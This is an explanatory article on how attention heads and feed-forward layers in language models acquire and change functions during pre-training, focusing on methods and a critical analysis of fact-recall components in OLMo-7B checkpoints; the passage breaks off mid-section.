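# Do Language Model Components Change Function During Pre-training?

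## What are the components of a language model, and how are they studied over training?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out mostly random. During pre-training, an optimisation procedure works through a huge body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually followed more probable. The designers decide how the parts of the network connect but don't assign them functions. The parts acquire functions as the weights change, and researchers have found some that copy repeated phrases, some that carry names forward within a sentence, and some that matter mainly for recalling facts. Because the weights keep changing until pre-training ends, a part's function could change too. To find out whether this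 happens, researchers compare what the same part does in copies of the model saved at intervals during pre-training.

### Heads, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of Canada is", it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next. A model that has learned Canada's capital assigns a high probability to "Ottawa".

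Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Each token position has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. If h is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions:

- h′ = h + (the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)
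- h″ = h′ + (the output of the feed-forward layer, computed from h′)

The next layer starts from h″. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the heads and feed-forward layers have added up to that point. The sum leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, but it is close enough for a researcher to isolate one component's contribution and estimate its effect on the prediction.

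An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. In the example, a head at the final token "is" may put most of its weight on "Canada" and so bring information about Canada to the position where the model predicts the next token. Researchers have named some heads for their behaviour. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, and the output of a function vector (FV) head encodes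 which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

A feed-forward layer (FFN), which many papers call an MLP, transforms the vector h at each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors, and σ is a nonlinear function. Researchers often interpret this as a lookup table in which W₁ compares h with thousands of patterns, σ suppresses the weak matches, and W₂ adds a stored vector for each remaining match. For example, an input representing "Canada" would produce an output representing properties of Canada.

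Attention heads and feed-forward layers are both components, parts of the network with a fixed position. Papers name a head by its layer and number, so L9H8 is head 8 of layer 9. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and all 144 heads exist before training starts. Training changes the numbers in each head's four matrices but does not move heads or add new ones. We can therefore compare L9H8 after 1,000 training steps with L9H8 after 100,000 steps and ask whether its function has changed. Head numbers do not match up across separate training runs, because a layer sums the outputs of its heads and their order makes no difference. Two runs from different random starting weights can therefore put the same operation in differently numbered heads.

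### Finding out what a component does

A prediction depends on many components, and the subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task is called its circuit for that task. For example, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the circuit for this task includes heads that attend to the right name and copy it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, require a circuit to be faithful, meaning that the model should still answer "Mary" when the researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit (the values those parts of the network take on a particular input) with activations from a prompt in which the two names swap places. A circuit is a hypothesis about which parts matter, and this test gives it causal support. In practice,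 they look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Ablation and activation patching both intervene on the model directly. Ablation removes a component's output by replacing it with zero or an average. A researcher might set L9H8's output to zero on "The capital of Canada is" and check whether the probability of "Ottawa" drops. Activation patching replaces the output with one from another prompt. The researcher might save a head's output on "The capital of France is", insert it into the Canada run, and check whether the answer shifts from "Ottawa" towards "Paris". Patching is more specific than ablation because the prompts differ only in the country, so everything they share stays in place.

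Attribution divides credit for a model's output among its components without intervening in the run. In the running example, one computes how much the vector that a head adds at "is" raises the score of "Ottawa". This describes the head's contribution but can mislead about causes. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the contributions of individual heads, and it picked the correct relation in a sentence from five candidates about 90% of the time. This shows that the heads' outputs contain information about the relation, but not that later layers use it. They also warn that their credit scores explain the classifier's decision rather than the language model's own computation. Information flow routes, the method behind the OLMo-7B results on fact recall, is also an attribution method.

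Some attribution methods are closer to interventions because they use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without actually patching it. They need much less computation but are only approximate. Interventions can also mislead, because other components can compensate for one that is removed. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not prove that the component was unused.

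### How a model completes "The capital of Canada is"

The usual account of fact recall comes from work on fully trained models between 2022 and 2024. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that runs the model three times. The first run is clean and gives the right answer. In the second, the researcher corrupts the input by adding random noise to the subject's vectors (here, "Canada"), which damages the prediction. The third run is also corrupted, but the researcher restores one internal activation to its value from the clean run. The resulting rise in the correct answer's probability, compared with the second run, measures how much that activation contributes.

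Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also restored each kind of component separately at that token, and recovered up to 6.6 points with feed-forward layers and 1.6 with attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall the subject's properties, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

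Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, turned this into a three-step account. In the Canada prompt, early feed-forward layers first add information to the vector at "Canada" until it encodes many things associated with the country. Next, information about the relation, "capital of", reaches the final position. Heads in the upper layers, working from that position, then extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

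Ablations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) support each step. To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's vector into its 50 most probable tokens and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share was close to half in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing a run of early feed-forward layers cut it by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. In 68% of the queries, the top token in some attention layer's output was the model's final answer.

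Even in these early studies, the division of labour between heads and feed-forward layers was not clean. Geva and colleagues found that for about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own weights map the subject to the attribute, so heads store some facts too. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different order of events for capitals. In the smallest GPT-2, L9H8 and L10H0 attend to the country and carry its name, not its capital, to the final position, and a later feed-forward layer turns the country into the city. "Ottawa" therefore appears only at the end of the prompt, whereas in the three-step account it is already present at "Canada". A model can do both, and L9H8 does some of the conversion itself, since its weights alone map some countries to their capitals.

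Popovič and Färber summarise studies in which several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the last token, each contribute part of the answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing across 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the feed-forward account, but in Qwen-based models, restoring the earliest attention layers had a larger effect than restoring feed-forward layers. However, keeping those attention layers corrupted barely reduced the recovery, so the case for attention rested on a harsher ablation that zeroed five layers at a time. The Qwen results are still a reason not to assume that a finding about GPT-2 applies to every architecture.

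Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, challenge the idea that a fact has a location in a model. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject correctly for the model to give the right answer. The remaining layers received activations from a different subject. For a fact about Canada, for example, a few layers would process "Canada" while the rest received activations from "France". The minimal sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector as one, and many skipped layers in between. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set also gave the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They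 could not tell whether the models use the deeper sets in ordinary operation or only when an experimenter forces them to.

It still holds broadly that processing at the subject makes the attribute available and that attention moves information to the point of prediction. But it seems doubtful that each fact can be assigned to a single component, so a component that drops out of a fact's circuit may still be able to contribute to recalling that fact.

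### Checkpoints and the models that have them

All of these results describe models at the end of training. Studying how the models reached that state requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers who publish weights publish only the final ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report for a model released with intermediate checkpoints, argues that final weights alone cannot support much of the research people want to do.

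*Pythia* (2023) introduced the suite that most of the early work uses, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which Tigges and colleagues list as steps 0, 1, 2, 4, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the full run comes to about 300 billion. After the first thousand steps, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, and they don't show a change that appears and disappears between them. Many studies sample even more sparsely. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for instance, uses only 27 *Pythia* checkpoints, with gaps of 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, over most of the run.

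The checkpoints of the OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, extend much further into training. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with the training text and tools for looking up the text seen at each step. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 1 billion to roughly 4 trillion tokens into training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models of up to 32 billion parameters, released with checkpoints from every stage of training, and lists Marin and Apertus as other releases of the same kind. The evidence on how components change therefore comes from small and mid-sized open models. Outsiders cannot check whether the largest commercial systems develop in the same way without checkpoints from those systems.

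Repeating an analysis at every checkpoint multiplies the compute it needs, which affects the choice of method. Exact patching needs more runs as the model grows, so Tigges and colleagues instead ranked the connections with gradient-based attribution, then tested the resulting circuits by intervention. Even with this method, they left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit search.

Each checkpoint yields a set of components for the task in question, and the usual way to compare two such sets is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity. It is the number of members the sets share divided by the number of distinct members in both together:

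IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the heads that matter for recalling capitals are L5H1, L6H3, L9H8 and L10H0 at step 10,000, and L9H8, L10H0, L11H2 and L11H7 at step 20,000. Half of each set is the same, but the sets share only two of six distinct heads, so the IoU is 2/6, or about 0.33. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. It depends only on which heads are in each set, so a head whose measured importance falls just below the cutoff lowers the score as much as a head that has stopped contributing altogether.

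## What counts as a component changing its function?

A low IoU between two checkpoints shows that the list of important heads has changed, but not what happened to any one head on it. To find that out, a researcher has to measure the head's effect on more than one task at both checkpoints. Take two functions. Function A is general: copying a phrase that has already occurred, which helps with almost any kind of text. Function B is specific: recalling capital cities. The effect of component c on function A at checkpoint t is

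E_A(c, t) = P_A(t) − P_A(t, with c ablated)

where P_A(t) is the average probability that the model gives to the correct token on prompts that call for A. E_B(c, t) is the same difference on prompts that call for B. In the examples below, a component has a function if ablating it lowers this probability by at least 5 percentage points.

### The possible histories of a component

The table compares invented heads at an early and a late checkpoint. It splits A by type of text because a head can stop copying in code while still copying in prose. Each cell gives the early effect, then the late one, in percentage points.

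| History | What happens | A in prose | A in code | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The head keeps A | 20 → 21 | 18 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| Extension | It keeps A and gains B | 20 → 19 | 18 → 18 | 1 → 15 |
| Narrowing | It keeps A on fewer kinds of input | 20 → 19 | 18 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Reassignment | It loses A and gains B | 20 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 0 → 16 |
| Recruitment | It starts idle and gains B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 14 |
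| Retirement | It loses A and gains nothing | 20 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Relocation (old head) | A moves away from this head | 20 → 1 | 18 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Relocation (new head) | A moves to this head | 0 → 19 | 1 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

Relocation moves a function from one component to another, so it takes two rows. Someone who measured only one of the two heads would call the old head retired or the new head recruited. These changes can also combine. If function A moves to another head while the old head gains function B, A has relocated and the old head has been reassigned.

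Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, describe real cases in a very small transformer, which has two layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. They ablated one head at a time, ran the model on 100,000 text samples and collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most. They compared the results after 8,500 and 50,000 training steps. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 (layer 0, head 0) helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By 50,000 steps, this function had moved to head 1:0, which had shown no involvement earlier, and head 0:0 kept only a narrower version of it, helping where "ago" completes a word, as in "Santiago".

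Head 0:7 in the same model looks more like reassignment. Early in training, it helped to complete common sequences such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". Wang and colleagues classed its function at the end of training as matching brackets and quotation marks, and the early sequences no longer appeared among its 1,000 tokens. But those tokens are ranked by how much they depend on the head, so the early sequences could have dropped off the list because brackets came to depend on it even more. In that case, the head may have kept its old function, and the change would be extension. Measuring the head's effect on the early sequences at 50,000 steps would show whether it did.

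Effect sizes can mislead because they depend on the rest of the network. Other heads can compensate for an ablated one, so a head can seem to have lost its function even if its weights haven't changed. Early in training, a score near zero may reflect what the whole model can't do yet. A model that cannot yet recall any capitals gives "Ottawa" a probability close to zero with or without a given head, so every head scores about zero on B. Two checkpoints also don't show what happened between them. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text. This pattern had largely disappeared by the end of training, so a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would have missed it.

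### Label, function and reuse

"This head changed its function" can mean three things. The weakest is that the head's role changed, where a role is the label a component gets under a study's measurement rule. The evidence for a role change is that the same rule gives different labels at two checkpoints more often than noise alone would.

A head's label can change when the head itself barely does, for example if its effect falls just below the cutoff. A label can also change without any change in the model, as when *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a study of heads that detect repeated tokens, reclassified one of its heads, L3H0, as a "prefix-attention" head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes the usual way of naming heads, which is to choose some tasks, find the heads that matter for them, and name the heads accordingly. The same head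 might have got a different name if researchers had chosen other tasks. The paper also argues that sorting heads into separate named classes makes it hard to see how they are related or how they evolved, which is a serious drawback for anyone studying training.

A stronger claim is that the head's causal function changed. Showing this for reassignment takes four measurements, all from interventions, with A high early and low late, and B low early and high late. A study can easily have fewer than four. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tracked heads in the Pythia models that begin with high induction scores and later become function vector heads. The function vector score comes from an intervention, so its rise is causal evidence. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that follows the induction pattern. A fall in that score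 shows that the head attends differently, but it doesn't directly show that the model has stopped relying on the head for copying.

The strongest claim is reuse, meaning that the head's earlier function helped it acquire the later one. Reuse doesn't require the head to lose anything, so it can occur in extension as well as in reassignment. L9H8 in the smallest GPT-2 might be an example. It carries the country's name forward and converts some countries to capitals itself. If it first learned to attend to the country, it would only have needed to adjust its output to start supplying the capital. This is a guess, because Lv and colleagues studied the finished model, and their results don't show whether the head carried names before it converted countries to capitals.

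Even if checkpoints did show that order, it wouldn't be enough to show reuse. The head might sit at a depth that suits both functions, late enough for information about the country to be available and early enough for later layers to use the result. And among hundreds of heads, some that once did A will probably end up doing B by coincidence. Ablating the head in the finished model doesn't help either. As Barez and colleagues point out about induction heads, an ablation shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Reuse is a claim about how training would have gone if the head had not acquired A, so the evidence has to come from changing the training. For instance, one could prevent a head from acquiring A and see whether it then acquires B later, less well or not at all. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction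 heads during training for this reason, but leave the experiment to future work.

### More specialised heads do not mean that general heads specialised

Many findings about training concern the population of components, such as how many are general and how many are specialised at each checkpoint. Suppose two models each have 100 heads. At an early checkpoint, both have 40 general heads, 5 specialised heads and 55 idle ones. At a late checkpoint, both have 40 general, 30 specialised and 30 idle. The counts are the same, but the heads moved between classes in different ways:

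| Move | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to specialised | 25 | 0 |
| General to specialised | 0 | 25 |
| Idle to general | 0 | 25 |

In both models, the number of specialised heads rose from 5 to 30 while the number of general heads stayed at 40, so the general share of active heads fell from 89% to 57%. These counts don't show whether general heads became specialised. Some did in Model Y, but in Model X no general head ever specialised, and every new specialised head had previously been idle.

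Whether IoU distinguishes the two models depends on which class of heads we compute it for. For the general heads, it is 1 in Model X, where the set never changes, and 15/65 (about 0.23) in Model Y, where only 15 of the original 40 remain. For the specialised heads, it is 5/30 (about 0.17) in both models, because IoU doesn't depend on where the new members came from. We need to count moves instead, as in the table, using each head's position to identify it from one checkpoint to the next.

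*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracks the proportions of several kinds of specialised head during training and finds that the proportion of one kind, which it calls mixture heads, stays stable. This could mean that the same heads remain mixture heads throughout, or that some stop being mixture heads and others replace them.

The overall trend across heads can even be the opposite of the trend in individual heads. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tracked individual heads in OLMo-7B and labelled each one general, specialised in one of several ways, or deactivated. The number of specialised heads grew, although specialised heads tended to move towards more general roles. This happened because heads became specialised faster than others stopped being specialised, and many of the newly specialised heads had previously been deactivated.

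In that scheme, "deactivated" means that a head has no role on the study's prompts, which are all about facts. Such a head could still help close brackets in code. If it then starts contributing to fact recall, the study counts it as an inactive head becoming active, when it has actually added to or replaced a function that nobody measured. So even a count of individual moves covers only the functions that the prompts test.

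### Heads with several functions, and heads that only look general

The histories in the first table assume that we can list what a head does, which is optimistic for most heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The estimate is rough because it rests on their own reading of the features, but they checked one case by ablation. Head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and also helps to complete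 web addresses. Ablating it affected each task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

Ablation removes everything a head does at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that it can therefore show that a head matters without showing which function it serves. Kissane and colleagues addressed this problem for head 10.2 by building a separate set of prompts for each task. Some pairs of functions are harder to separate. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head, L12H0, that both continues sequences and completes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", the next token could be "Second", which continues the sequence, or the start of "FLC", which completes the acronym. The effect of an ablation on a prompt like this could come from either function.

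A fall in a head's score for one function is harder to interpret when the head has several. Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the falling scores of their induction heads. The heads may stop doing induction as the function vector mechanism takes over, which would be reassignment in the terms used here. Or they may do both, and their induction scores fall only because their attention now has to serve more than one purpose, which would be extension. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

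A "general" label can be just as hard to interpret. It may mean that the head performs one operation that is useful in many places. L10H0, the other head that carries the country's name forward in the smallest GPT-2, seems to be such a head. Lv and colleagues found that it cannot itself turn the country into a capital and is active across a variety of tasks, including some that depend only on examples in the prompt. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads that help with different linguistic problems in different language pairs. The paper suggests that such a head's contributions to the residual stream share a component across these tasks, which would make the head truly general.

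But the label can also mean that the prompts were too coarse to separate several specific functions. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of the smallest GPT-2 are both induction heads, and they look redundant on ordinary repeated text. Kissane and colleagues told them apart by varying how many tokens of an earlier passage the prompt repeats before the model has to continue it. With one repeated token, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 stayed below 0.3 and passed 0.7 only with longer repeats. They then took real text with longer repeats and changed a token so that only one still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. A study that used only long repeats would have given both heads the same label. It would also have classified head 5.1 as retaining its function even if the head had responded to short repeats earlier in training and then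 narrowed to long ones.

Whether a change in function is detected also depends on the size of the component. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method is more likely to label a unit general the more parts it contains, and a feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. If one group of neurons in a layer helps with facts about capitals, another with sports and a third with languages, the layer contributes to all three kinds of fact and is labeled general, though none of the groups is general. If the sports neurons later switched to capitals and another group took over sports, the layer's label would not change.

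## What happened to the fact-recall components of OLMo-7B?

The main evidence on how fact-recall components develop comes from OLMo-7B. For sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", Hakimi and colleagues worked out which of the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers contributed to each token, then gave every component a role. They did this at 40 checkpoints and on the final model. They conclude that language models first rely on general-purpose components, "which later specialize as training progresses". As mentioned above, many of the newly specialised heads had previously been deactivated, although the quoted wording suggests that general heads turned into fact-recall heads.

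### The facts and the checkpoints

The 160 facts belong to ten relations. Hakimi and colleagues group seven of these, with 113 facts, as location-based. The group includes capitals, landmarks and company headquarters, but also official languages and sports. In the other three relations, with 47 facts, the answer is the name of an author, a chief executive or a film director.

The researchers tried ten wordings for each relation and kept the best. A fact entered the dataset only if the final model gave the correct first token a probability above 75% and the runner-up less than 10%. The dataset therefore excludes any fact that the model could recall halfway through training but later lost, so the study cannot show what happens to the components involved when a model forgets.

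The checkpoints run from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, with one every 5,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. Hakimi and colleagues replaced the checkpoint at step 115,000 with a nearby one because of an issue they don't describe. A user of Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, has asked whether the file for that step is identical to the final model. If it is, that would explain the substitution.

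Accuracy on the first token of the answer reached 80% at checkpoint 5 (104 billion tokens) for the location group, but only at checkpoint 14 (293 billion) for names. By about checkpoint 13, the right name was among the model's ten most probable tokens much more often than it was the most probable one. Hakimi and colleagues think names take longer because there are more prominent people than prominent places to choose from. A simpler explanation, suggested by their own corpus counts, is that the model had far more chances to learn about the places. Subjects and answers in the location group occur about 92,000 times each on average, compared with about 2,000 times in the name group.

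### How information flow routes work

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, introduced the method that decides whether a component contributed to a token. They treat the model's computation as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, either just after a layer's attention heads or just after its feed-forward layer. Each edge is something that adds to that node: the stream as it was before, the output of a head, or the output of the feed-forward layer. The vector y at a node is therefore a sum, y = z₁ + … + zₘ, and the method gives each term a share of the credit:

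- proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)
- importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The closer a term lies to the total, the more credit it gets. Take four terms that add up to y = (5, 4), so that ‖y‖₁ = 9:

| Term | Vector | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (4, 3) | 2 | 7 | 0.7 |
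| Head A | (2, 0) | 7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Head C | (−1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Head C changed the total but gets no credit because its vector points away from the total. The method can therefore miss heads that work by cancelling part of the stream.

To find the circuit for one token, the algorithm works backwards from the prediction:

1. It starts from the last vector in the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the token. For "Ottawa", this is the position of "of".
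2. It computes the importance of every term in that vector's sum.
3. It keeps the terms above a cutoff τ and drops the rest.
4. It moves to the vectors from which the surviving terms came, and repeats the process down to the input tokens.

The method further splits a head's output into one piece for each position the head attends to, and scores each piece separately. A head counts as active if at least one piece is kept. In the Canada sentence, a head might belong to the circuit for "Ottawa" only because of the information it moves from "Canada" to "of".

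All this takes a single run of the model. On a task where the smallest GPT-2 has to pick the right one of two names, Ferrando and Voita traced 50 examples in about 5 seconds, while an automated search that uses patching took 8 minutes. This speed makes it practical to analyze 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. Hakimi and colleagues say their whole analysis took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. They also point out that the method removes nothing from the model, so other components have nothing to compensate for.

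Another argument for tracing is that patching results depend on the comparison prompt. Ferrando and Voita studied a task in which the model completes "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The heads thought to do the "greater than" operation seemed as important as in the original when the comparison prompt's start year ended in 01, but less important when it ended in 00. Tracing doesn't need a comparison prompt, although it can use one.

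Importance measures how closely a term resembles the sum it joins, which can differ from how much the term raises the probability of "Ottawa". A role switch in this study therefore means only that a component's label changed. Importance is also a share of a total, so if earlier layers come to add more to the residual stream, a head's share can fall below the cutoff while the head does exactly what it did before.

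The trace also starts from the model's last vector rather than from a chosen answer, so it follows whatever the model computes there, right or wrong. Until checkpoint 14, the model's top prediction was wrong for more than a fifth of the name facts. A head in the circuit for a wrong answer is not yet helping to recall the fact.

The method also finds heads that aren't specific to the task. In the two-names task, Ferrando and Voita found several heads that were active on nearly every prompt, including comparison prompts in which no name repeats. Some of these heads attend to the previous token. In Llama 2 7B, which is about the same size as OLMo-7B, almost all the heads that were active on nearly every prompt were by far the most important in their layers. A trace of a sentence about Canada will include heads like these as well as any that handle facts about countries.

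### Four roles, one label per component

Hakimi and colleagues turn these circuits into roles by counting where each component is active. For a given checkpoint, let a(c, f, T) be the share of the token positions in T at which component c is in the circuit, in the sentence for fact f. The four scores differ in which positions they include and which facts they average over:

- General: G(c) = (1/160) Σ a(c, f, every token except the final full stop), summed over all facts
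- Entity: E(c) = (1/160) Σ a(c, f, subject and answer), summed over all facts
- Relation-answer: Rᵣ(c) = (1/nᵣ) Σ a(c, f, answer), summed over the nᵣ facts in relation r
- Answer-specific: F_f(c) = a(c, f, answer), for a single fact f

The paper also calls the last role "fact-answer". An attention head qualifies for a role if its score exceeds a threshold θ of 0.1, while for feed-forward layers θ is 0.9. Ferrando and Voita explain that feed-forward layers generally score higher because the method divides the attention step among many heads but leaves the feed-forward step whole.

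A component can pass several of these tests at once, so Hakimi and colleagues subtract the broader sets from the narrower ones. If J_g, J_e, J_r and J_f are the sets that pass the four tests, the final labels are:

- general: H_g = J_g
- entity: H_e = J_e − J_g
- relation-answer: H_r = J_r − J_e − J_g
- answer-specific: H_f = J_f − J_r − J_e − J_g

Components that pass no test count as deactivated. Each component ends up with one label, the broadest for which it qualifies.

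A head can be labeled general without being active at every token. If the Canada sentence has seven tokens, a head that is in the circuit only for "Ottawa" has a general activation of 1/7, or about 0.14. If it reached similar values across the dataset, it would be labeled general despite being active only at answers. Such a head might be a dedicated fact-recall head that serves all ten relations.

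The relation-answer label can also be misleading, because it covers every token of the answer. Once a model has produced "Suzanne", adding "Collins" requires little information about who wrote *The Hunger Games*. A head that only helps to finish names could still get the relation-answer label for authors.

### The numbers of general and specialised heads both rose

The number of active heads almost quadrupled between the first checkpoint and the final model. The figures in the entity row are derived from the totals that Hakimi and colleagues give.

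| Role | At 20 billion tokens | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

The share of active heads that were general fell from 83% at the start to 55% at the end. The claim that broad components come first and specialised ones later is based on this fall, and it holds for the population of heads as a whole. But the number of general heads also rose, by 139, so their share fell because the number of specialised heads grew faster. As with the two invented models in the previous section, these totals don't show which heads changed from one category to another.

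Nearly 60% of the heads remain deactivated in the final model, though some of them probably matter for other kinds of text. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads most important for addition in Llama 2 are among the least important on ordinary web text, and that other heads are important for code and for languages other than English.

Heads switch roles often in the early and late layers and less often in layers 10–18. Facts about names are a partial exception. They involve more heads in those middle layers than facts about places do, and the heads switch more often between the relation-answer and answer-specific roles. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of names, but the model was also still learning the names during much of the period, which could have the same effect.

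### Where the specialised heads came from

Hakimi and colleagues report every kind of switch for each of four stretches of training. The table below sums their counts across all four, with the old role in the rows and the new role in the columns.

| From | To general | To entity | To relation-answer | To answer-specific | To deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | – | 43 | 234 | 17 | 11 |
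| Entity | 47 | – | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 338 | 58 | – | 314 | 170 |
| Answer-specific | 23 | 16 | 415 | – | 588 |
| Deactivated | 36 | 18 | 295 | 763 | – |

Heads became answer-specific 1,110 times. In 763 of those cases (69%), they had been deactivated at the previous checkpoint, and in 17 (under 2%) they had been general. Heads became relation-answer 990 times, and in 234 of those cases (about 24%) they had been general. This is the strongest support in the data for the idea that general heads specialise. But relation-answer heads became general 338 times, so the net movement between these two roles was towards general.

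The net increase in specialised heads across all three roles also came entirely from the deactivated pool. General heads moved into a specialised role 294 times, while specialised heads became general 408 times. That net transfer of 114 heads accounts for most of the general group's growth of 139.

These totals count switches, and one head can switch many times. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, heads entered the answer-specific role 650 times and left it 654 times, so the number of heads in that role barely changed despite the frequent switching. The totals also don't quite match the counts in the previous table. They reproduce the rise in general heads from 94 to 233 exactly, but they imply about 118 relation-answer and 79 answer-specific heads at the end, while the paper reports 78 and 99. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it is too small to affect the direction of the flows.

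The totals don't show how many of the first general heads later specialised, but we can estimate this from the IoU between the general heads at each checkpoint and those in the final model. Hakimi and colleagues report that this IoU rose from about 0.3 to about 0.8. The first checkpoint had 94 general heads and the final model had 233, so an IoU of 0.3 means that the two sets share about 75 heads. The other 19 or so original general heads would have had a different label at the end. The 0.3 is approximate, but even with an IoU of 0.25 that number would be no more than about 30. The final model has 177 relation-answer and answer-specific heads, so only a small part of them can have been general heads at the first checkpoint.

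Hakimi and colleagues also fitted a Markov chain to estimate how likely a head is to keep its role or switch to each of the other four by the next checkpoint. General heads stayed general with probability 0.95 and became relation-answer heads with probability 0.04. Deactivated heads stayed deactivated with probability 0.96. Relation-answer heads kept their role with probability 0.72 and became general (0.11), answer-specific (0.10), deactivated (0.05) or entity (0.02) heads.

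An answer-specific head kept its role with probability 0.48. If these probabilities held throughout, it would keep that role for about two checkpoints, or some 40 billion tokens, while a general head would keep its role for about 20 checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues summarise the chain by saying that specialised heads tend towards more general roles. This fits relation-answer heads, but only barely (0.11 against 0.10). Answer-specific heads most often became deactivated (0.29), followed by relation-answer (0.21), and almost never became general (0.01).

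### How a label can switch while the head's work on answers stays the same

The subtraction step makes a component's label depend on activity that has nothing to do with the role it receives. Consider an invented head that helps with answers about capitals:

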